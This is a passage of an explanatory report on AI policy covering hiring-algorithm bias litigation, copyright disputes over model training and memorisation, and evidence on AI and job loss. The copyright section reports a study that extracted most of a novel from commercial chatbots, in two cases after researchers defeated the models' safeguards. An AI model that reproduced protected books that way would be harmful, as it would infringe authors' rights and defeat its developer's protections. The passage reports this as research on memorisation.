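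A disparate impact claim fits software better than a disparate treatment claim because the applicant does not have to prove intent. In a disparate treatment case, the employer can argue that it relied on the tool in good faith and had no reason to suspect a problem, according to Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*. Connecticut law has limited such arguments since 1 October 2026 by barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

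US regulators look for disparate impact with the *four-fifths rule*. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 suggests a problem if the difference is also statistically significant. If an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The rule compares only selection rates, so a tool could pass while being much less accurate for one group.

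The result can depend on how many jobs the calculation combines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the software compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the same role. Across all jobs, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test comfortably. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. On that basis, the study found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions it could test, even after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

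The games did not ask about race or use obvious proxies for it, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, but racial gaps still appeared. The findings are limited because only 40% of applicants had reported their race and because an employer might be able to justify some of the gaps as job-related.

Correcting a biased tool can itself create legal problems. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, and Raghavan and colleagues discuss how technical methods of removing bias conflict with discrimination law. In advertising, by contrast, *Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how Meta answered claims of discrimination by adding a second algorithm that rebalanced who saw its ads.

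Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told them to give that enforcement low priority. Applicants can still sue, because Congress expressly added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991 and the order cannot repeal that law. But they now have to do more of the work of bringing a case themselves, and few rejected applicants know which program scored them. OnLabor's *Europe Is Regulating AI Hiring. Why Isn’t America?* notes that claims of algorithmic bias remain rare given how widely employers use AI.

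### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. Mobley, who is Black and over 40, says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before an employer had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under this theory, any developer that acts as a deployer's agent can be liable alongside the deployer.

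In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026. In one, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, arguing that no evidence showed its AI had scored the people in it. In the other, it opposed wider classes for race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said each customer switches on and configures the features at issue.

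According to Mills, a hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, those applicants would have to sue separately, and many would probably give up. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics suggests why the dispute over group claims is hard to settle. One company's models can affect Black applicants very differently from job to job, which supports handling their claims separately, but an individual applicant could never have found that pattern.

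### Audits in New York, new rules in Colorado and the EU

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The audit reports selection ratios, but the tool does not have to pass the four-fifths test. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audits cover only race and gender, so they would not detect the age discrimination alleged against Workday.

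Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that Cornell University researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use a covered tool, and others can argue that their staff make the real decision, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

The city has not checked compliance very well either. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State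 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the law would still be partly mismatched to the problem, since an employer can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it could take effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*, 2026).

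The attorney general's draft rules for the new law cover matters such as meaningful human review of automated decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses need at least 12 months to prepare. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw finds too vague to plan around. That focus would also be poorly suited to biased software, because employers seldom intend the bias. Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier law, so the timetable may still slip.

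The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants that the software is in use and assign competent staff to oversee it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed these duties, without changing them, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

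Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only postponed the problem. The delay leaves applicants without the new protections for 16 more months. They can still rely on older EU equality law, which bans *indirect discrimination*, a concept close to disparate impact.

### Do these laws drive out fairer tools?

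Critics argue that such rules can make hiring less fair by pushing employers back to human judgement. Columbia News Service quotes a lawyer, Michael Schulman, as saying that some employers had stopped using AI because of New York's law. Some of his clients had hoped AI would help them find more diverse candidates. Finance firms, for example, have often recruited through alumni associations and word of mouth. The experiments give this argument some support, since human employers contacted fewer applicants with Black names while some recent models showed no significant gap.

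The evidence that firms are dropping fairer tools is weak, however. It comes mostly from what lawyers have heard from clients, and nobody has shown that the abandoned tools were fairer than the recruiters who replaced them. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, complained that the law "has no teeth", but she does not want people to make every decision either. She told Columbia News Service that humans had underestimated women, people of color and people with disabilities for decades.

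In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of a real recruitment platform, Bogers (2026) found that recruiters working alone produced lists fairer on gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. Human involvement does not always help. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people showed little racial bias when they chose candidates unaided, but copied the bias of a simulated AI when given its recommendations. The effect of Colorado's requirement for "meaningful" review will therefore depend on whether reviewers look beyond the software's list.

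Employers also have reasons other than fairness to keep these tools. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments in which candidates shortlisted using AI interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from résumés. The cost of a yearly audit may be small compared with that improvement.

Comparing an average tool with an average recruiter also leaves out scale. A prejudiced recruiter can reject someone at one firm, but many firms may buy the same software, so a tool could be fairer than most recruiters and still shut some people out of far more jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than expected by chance. In the large experiment with human employers, by contrast, rejections at different firms looked statistically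 independent.

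## When does training on or reproducing protected work break copyright?

A developer can be sued for copyright infringement even if its language model works perfectly, as Anthropic was by Andrea Bartz. Such disputes are over permission and payment, so money can usually settle them.

Copyright gives the owner of a book, song or picture the exclusive right to copy it, with exceptions that vary by country. An AI developer can infringe that right in three ways. It may obtain works illegally, for instance from a pirate website. It also copies works when it trains a model on them, because the software has to store and process the text. Finally, the trained model may reproduce a work for a user. Courts judge these acts separately, so a developer can win on one and lose on another. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, also raises the question of whether the trained model is itself a copy.

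### How much of a book a model contains

A model consists of numbers, called weights, rather than text files, but it may still be able to reproduce some passages from its training data word for word. Researchers call this *memorisation*.

Researchers can use probabilities to measure whether a model has memorized a passage. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage gives the chance that the model will write that passage exactly. For a 50-token passage, that chance reaches 50% only if the model assigns the right token a probability of about 98.6% at each step, since 0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.5. A model that had learned only a novelist's style would almost never assign such high probabilities throughout the passage.

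*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied this kind of test to 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The figure was about 4% for a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023. Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.1% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta.

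Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots and measured how much of the same Harry Potter novel they could extract from each in long, nearly exact passages.

| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Did the researchers have to defeat safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
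| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures are not a ranking because the settings differed from model to model, and all four developers have since released newer models. But they do show that both sides' usual arguments in court are wrong, because a model retains more than general patterns but less than everything its developer copied.

### Fair use in three American cases

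US law allows *fair use* of protected work without permission. Judges weigh four factors, and no single one is decisive. They ask whether the use is *transformative*, meaning it adds something new with a different purpose, and they give creative works more protection than factual ones. They also consider how much the user took and how the use affects the market for the original.

Courts have applied these factors to AI training in three rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both filed in California, authors sued developers of language models. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, a legal publisher sued a start-up that had built a rival search tool.

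| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Highly transformative; favours Anthropic | Highly transformative; favours Meta | Same purpose as the original; favours Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Creative books; favours authors | Creative books; favours authors | Largely factual; slightly favours ROSS |
| Amount taken | Whole books, but reasonable for training; favours Anthropic | The same; favours Meta | More than ROSS needed; favours Thomson Reuters |
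| Effect on the market | No substitute for the books; favours Anthropic | Could have favoured the authors, who lacked evidence; favours Meta | A direct rival; favours Thomson Reuters |

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz* that Anthropic could train on the books, and could also buy printed copies and scan them. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that Alsup analysed this library separately from the training. He held that building it was not fair use, so a later lawful purpose did not excuse the piracy.

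Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, but disagreed with Alsup about market harm. Alsup had compared the authors' fear of AI-written competitors to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many writers. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can quickply produce countless competing books. On his theory, known as *market dilution*, these books count against the developer even if none of them copies a sentence from the authors' work. He expected it to make unlicensed training illegal in many cases. Meta won because the 13 authors had hardly argued the point and had no evidence for it.

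On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first US appeals court ruling on AI training, in *ROSS*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from decisions, and based questions on thousands of headnotes. The court held that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use.

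ROSS had argued that its customers never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges replied that both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court decisions, but headnotes were quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS had taken less than a tenth of 1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but that made no difference because each one is a complete work.

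Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative. The tool found existing passages and did not write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect others to test the reasoning in pending cases. The reasoning would probably hurt a developer most where a chatbot does the same job as the work it learned from, such as summarising the news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper. It would matter less for a model that learned grammar from the same newspaper and now writes software.

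### What Anthropic paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library. US law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With roughly 482,000 works at issue, the total could have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026).

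Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the Bartz v Anthropic settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). The claims rate was 91.3%. Owners of 1,802 works, about 0.4% of the total, opted out and kept their right to sue. Several people have appealed (Writer Beware, 2026, *Anthropic Settlement Update*).

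The settlement pays for past piracy. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over anything its models reproduce. It excludes most of the seven million files, partly because many were duplicates and partly because books qualified only if an owner had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports that the settlement sets no precedent for other developers.

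### The OpenAI litigation

At the start of December 2026, US courts had not settled whether developers may train generative models on protected work without permission. The most important pending case combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the New York Times, the Authors Guild, the novelist George R. R. Martin and others. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, to decide the fair-use question without a trial. Neither the California rulings nor the Third Circuit's decision binds Stein.

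Outsiders filed 56 briefs, probably a record for a copyright case at this level. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side. At least 44 of them discuss market dilution. Stein also has not yet decided whether the book authors can sue as a class. A class action would greatly increase the sum at stake.

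### Europe's opt-out

The European Union has no general fair-use rule, but a 2019 directive makes an exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the owner must opt out in a form that software can read. Research organisations may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

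An American author therefore has to persuade a judge afterwards that the copying was unfair, while a European author can opt out beforehand. Opting out can be difficult in practice, because a photographer can put an opt-out on her own website but not on every site that has copied her pictures, and the opt-out can't remove them from models that developers have already trained. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's claim partly because the stock-photo site had written its opt-out in ordinary English, which the court did not consider machine-readable by 2021 standards.

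Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated programs should leave alone. In the OpenAI litigation, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that ignoring this file amounted to breaking through a technical barrier. Kang reports that the court dismissed the claim because such directives are "merely requests".

European regulators give robots.txt more weight. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they do. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

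- adopt a copyright policy and put someone in charge of it
- collect only lawfully accessible material, without getting round paywalls, and avoid known piracy sites
- obey robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable opt-outs
- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected work
- give rights holders a contact point for complaints

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The copyright chapter doesn't require developers to pay anyone, so its effect on authors' incomes depends on how many opt out and can then sell a licence.

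### Is the model itself a copy?

Two European courts gave opposite answers in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects fees for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple requests. The judges reasoned that this could not be chance, so the model must contain the lyrics and was to that extent a copy. They held that the text and data mining exception covers analysing texts for training but not storing whole works inside a model. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

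A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Judge Joanna Smith disagreed, because the model's weights did not store any of Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade-mark claim about images that reproduced its watermark. Smith later allowed it to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

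The courts were applying different laws to different models, so both rulings could be correct. The memorisation studies suggest that the answer should also vary by work. Llama 3.1 clearly contains a large part of *Harry Potter* but appears to contain little of *Sandman Slim*. A great deal of money depends on this because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* explains. They have done so with bootleg DVDs and could do the same with a model that cost far more to build than any licence fee.

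### The first case at the EU's top court

The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on generative AI. Its first case comes from Hungary, where the news publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. An advocate general, whose advice does not bind the court, gave his view on 3 November 2026.

Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He still gave the provisional view that training involves copying, but that the mining exception generally covers it. His advice shows how much a claimant depends on knowing what a developer trained on. The AI Act now requires a public summary of each model's training data, but the summary names only the largest sources, which might not include a small Hungarian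 publisher.

Szpunar was less favourable to Google on what Gemini does after training. When a user asks about current events, the chatbot fetches articles from the web. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this could infringe publishers' rights if Google gets past a paywall to read an article, or if Gemini follows an article's wording closely enough for users to skip the original. Anyone could still repeat the facts in the article. The judges were still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If they follow Szpunar's advice, the EU will have a ruling on chatbot answers but still not on training.

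### Licensing or free use

Supporters of licensing argue that developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and should pay for text too. In a brief for the OpenAI case, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that a market in training licences already exists, so a developer that copies without paying causes a real loss. In 2024, for example, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence to let a technology company train on it. The alliance also argues that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

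Law professor Matthew Sag replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing on the scale of the internet is impossible. He also considers the argument about lost fees circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one. Free-use advocates add that limits on training could leave developers with older and less varied text, which might make bias worse.

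The two sides are partly talking about different material. A developer can negotiate with the few large companies that own most commercial music, but not with the owners of billions of web pages, many of whom are impossible to trace. Collecting societies such as GEMA offer a possible compromise, since they already charge bars and radio stations a standard fee and divide the money among their members. The European Parliament is exploring whether to make developers take out licences, while the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen has insisted that the mining exception covers training, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a licensing system could favour large foreign companies without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share of the money.

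Market dilution divides the two camps more sharply. It comes closest to novelists' fear that readers will buy cheap AI books instead of theirs. The Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, calls this "ordinary competition". Kang, who writes for the group, quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. If the new books copy nothing from Quinn's, she has no right to keep them off the market. Chhabria would reply that those books exist only because a developer copied novels to train the model. Even if he is right, dilution harms authors as a group, and an individual author would struggle to prove which sales she lost because the developer used her book.

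### What copyright leaves out

Copyright protects the words of a novel or the lines of a drawing, but not a style. An illustrator could lose her regular clients to an image generator that imitates her style and still have no copyright claim, if the developer trained it lawfully and its pictures don't reproduce hers. Her loss would be the same as if the developer had pirated her work, but any help would have to come from labour or social policy.

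Even when a claim succeeds, the money goes to the copyright owner, who may not be the person who made the work. Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes its editors wrote, so any damages from ROSS will go to the company. Newspapers usually own what their staff reporters write. In the Anthropic settlement, authors of most general-interest books share the payment equally with their publishers by default. A publisher that owns the copyright in its illustrations could license them to an AI developer and then use the model trained on them instead of hiring illustrators, without infringing anyone's copyright.

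## Is AI putting people out of work, and what can policy do about it?

A clerk whose employer buys software and stops hiring usually has nobody to sue, and neither does the illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator. Testing the model more carefully would help neither of them, because a more reliable model would probably take over more of their work. That leaves labour and tax policy, and the right policy depends on who is losing work and how.

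In December 2026, job displacement by AI was still too small to see in US national employment figures. The clearest change is that people in their early twenties are finding fewer openings in jobs such as software development and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### Exposed tasks, automated tasks and lost jobs

Most studies start from *exposure*, a rating of how much a language model could speed up the tasks in an occupation. Meng and Chen (2026) explain the most common version in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A task counts in full if a model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half a task if the model would need extra software to do so.

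A task can have a high exposure rating even if no one uses AI for it. An employer automates a task only when it has software do the work, and a job disappears only if the employer then needs fewer people. A bookkeeper's job could be highly exposed and partly automated but still safe if she spends the saved hours advising clients.

Figures on adoption don't measure displacement either. Census Bureau data reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) show that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, and more than 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup, which surveys employees instead of firms, found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Both results can be right, because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop the same as a large office and because employees use chatbots without being asked to. An office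 where one person drafts emails with ChatGPT may count as an adopter in both surveys.

### How cheaper output can cut jobs or add them

When AI takes over tasks, employers need fewer people to produce the same amount. But AI also adds work by creating new tasks, such as checking its output, and it can make a product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more people to produce it.

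Suppose 100 translators produce 1,000 pages a day, which their firms sell for $20 a page. AI then doubles each translator's output, and competition halves the price. The number of translators the firms now need depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies the number of pages sold by 2^*e*. Since each translator produces twice as many pages, the number of translators is multiplied by (2^*e*)/2.

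| Elasticity | Pages sold per day | Translators needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 (up 41%) | 71 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 (up 100%) | 100 | None |
| 1.5 | 2,828 (up 183%) | 141 | +41% |

The example assumes that wages and working hours stay the same, that labour is the only cost and the AI is free, and that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If firms kept half the saving and charged $15 a page, sales at an elasticity of 1.5 would rise to only about 1,540 pages, and 23 of the 100 translators would lose their jobs.

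The calculation also leaves out the rest of the economy. Customers who save money on translation may spend it on something else and create jobs there, though not necessarily jobs that a translator could do. Freelance work already shows such a shift. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

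New tasks are easier to observe. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 17% of those whose employers had promoted it. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

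### No wave of layoffs

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). With little immigration, it also takes fewer new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady, so we can't learn much about AI's effect on jobs from either number.

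Layoffs are more informative, and they are low. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls. In early November, new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest on record.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month, or roughly one in every 320 layoffs at September's overall rate. The count leaves out hiring freezes and vacant jobs that were never refilled, such as the IBM jobs described earlier, and it relies on the reasons employers choose to give. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, too steep a drop to reflect a change in what the software can do.

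### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known evidence of displacement. It uses payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

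The gap has grown since the study's first edition in August 2025, when it was 15% by the current method. That edition's well-known figure of 13% came from a different calculation. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and pay has hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

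Several other studies test this result with different data:

- *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, uses administrative records of hiring and employment by industry and state.
- Meng and Chen use the same kind of records, plus the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households.
- Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, use the household survey to follow people into and out of work. Both work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.
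- Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They then compared users of chatbots with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT.
- California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) counts claims for unemployment benefits by the claimant's occupation.

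| Study | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | To June 2026 | Ages 22–25: employment in exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | To mid-2025 | Ages 22–24: employment down 12% in the most exposed industries, mainly through fewer hires |
| Meng and Chen | To late 2025 (records) and September 2026 (survey) | Young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs down about 16% in the records; 12% or 2% in the survey, depending on the method |
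| Atkinson and Yamco | To September 2025 | Fewer young entrants finding exposed jobs; at most 0.1 points added to national unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | To December 2024 | No average effect larger than 2% on users' pay or hours |
| California Policy Lab | To May 2026 | No statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations; more claims from exposed graduates |

### Why the results differ

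Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies count different people. Workers in their early twenties make up less than a tenth of the labour force, so a large fall in their employment barely changes a national average. Benefit claims miss many young people, since someone who has never had a job normally can't claim. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer. Official figures would list that person under their most recent job, perhaps in a café, rather than as an unemployed programmer.

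Slower growth can also look like job loss. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that US employment in programming-heavy occupations was still rising, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that the growth rate had nearly halved.

The Danish results are harder to reconcile with the American ones. Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. That is evidence against the simple story that a firm buys AI and stops hiring graduates. However, a US study that Meng and Chen cite did find slower junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss any effect common to both, such as firms no longer hiring juniors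 because they expected to buy AI later.

Interest rates are another possible cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which barely changed the estimated gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI (from 17.9 points to 17.8). The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, so it may not fully capture the effect of the 2022 rises. *You’re (not) Hired* estimates that interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the decline.

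Education makes more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrank from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of young workers without a degree fell by about 15% in the most exposed occupations, compared with 9% for all workers under 30.

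Two findings make it harder to attribute the whole 19% to AI. ADP's clients are larger than typical US firms and employ more people in exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, where the true gap could have been zero. Meng and Chen also found that young workers in the same exposed industries lost ground by similar amounts around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before language models existed.

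In both of those recessions, however, employment in exposed industries also fell for older workers, whereas this time it has held steady for them. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in the United States, but nobody has shown by how much, and 19% is near the top of the plausible range.

### Unemployment benefits and notice of layoffs

Unemployment insurance is the main protection for people who lose their jobs. In most US states it replaces part of a worker's former pay for up to 26 weeks. It suits an experienced clerk whose employer dismisses her. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate that displaced workers in AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, with the heaviest losses among those aged 35 and over. But claimants need a record of recent earnings, so the programme does little for a graduate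 looking for a first job. If AI displaces workers mostly by reducing job openings, longer or more generous benefits would be poorly matched to the problem.

Layoff notice laws have the same gap. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff or plant closure, but it does not apply when a firm shrinks by leaving posts empty. In March 2025 New York State began asking on its notice form whether automation had contributed to a layoff, but in the first months no employer said it had.

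The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, fits the evidence better. It would require large companies to report both the workers they dismissed and the jobs they left unfilled because of AI. Its weakness is that employers would still decide what counts as "because of AI".

California has taken a different approach, using data it already holds. In July 2026 the state launched a public tracker of unemployment benefit claims by workers' exposure to AI (California Labor and Workforce Development Agency, *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker*, 2026). The tracker can show local increases in claims that a statewide average hides. TechInformed reports that claims from highly exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area have risen by more than 50% since ChatGPT's release. The tracker doesn't provide financial support,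 but it could show officials where to send help.

### Retraining and wage insurance

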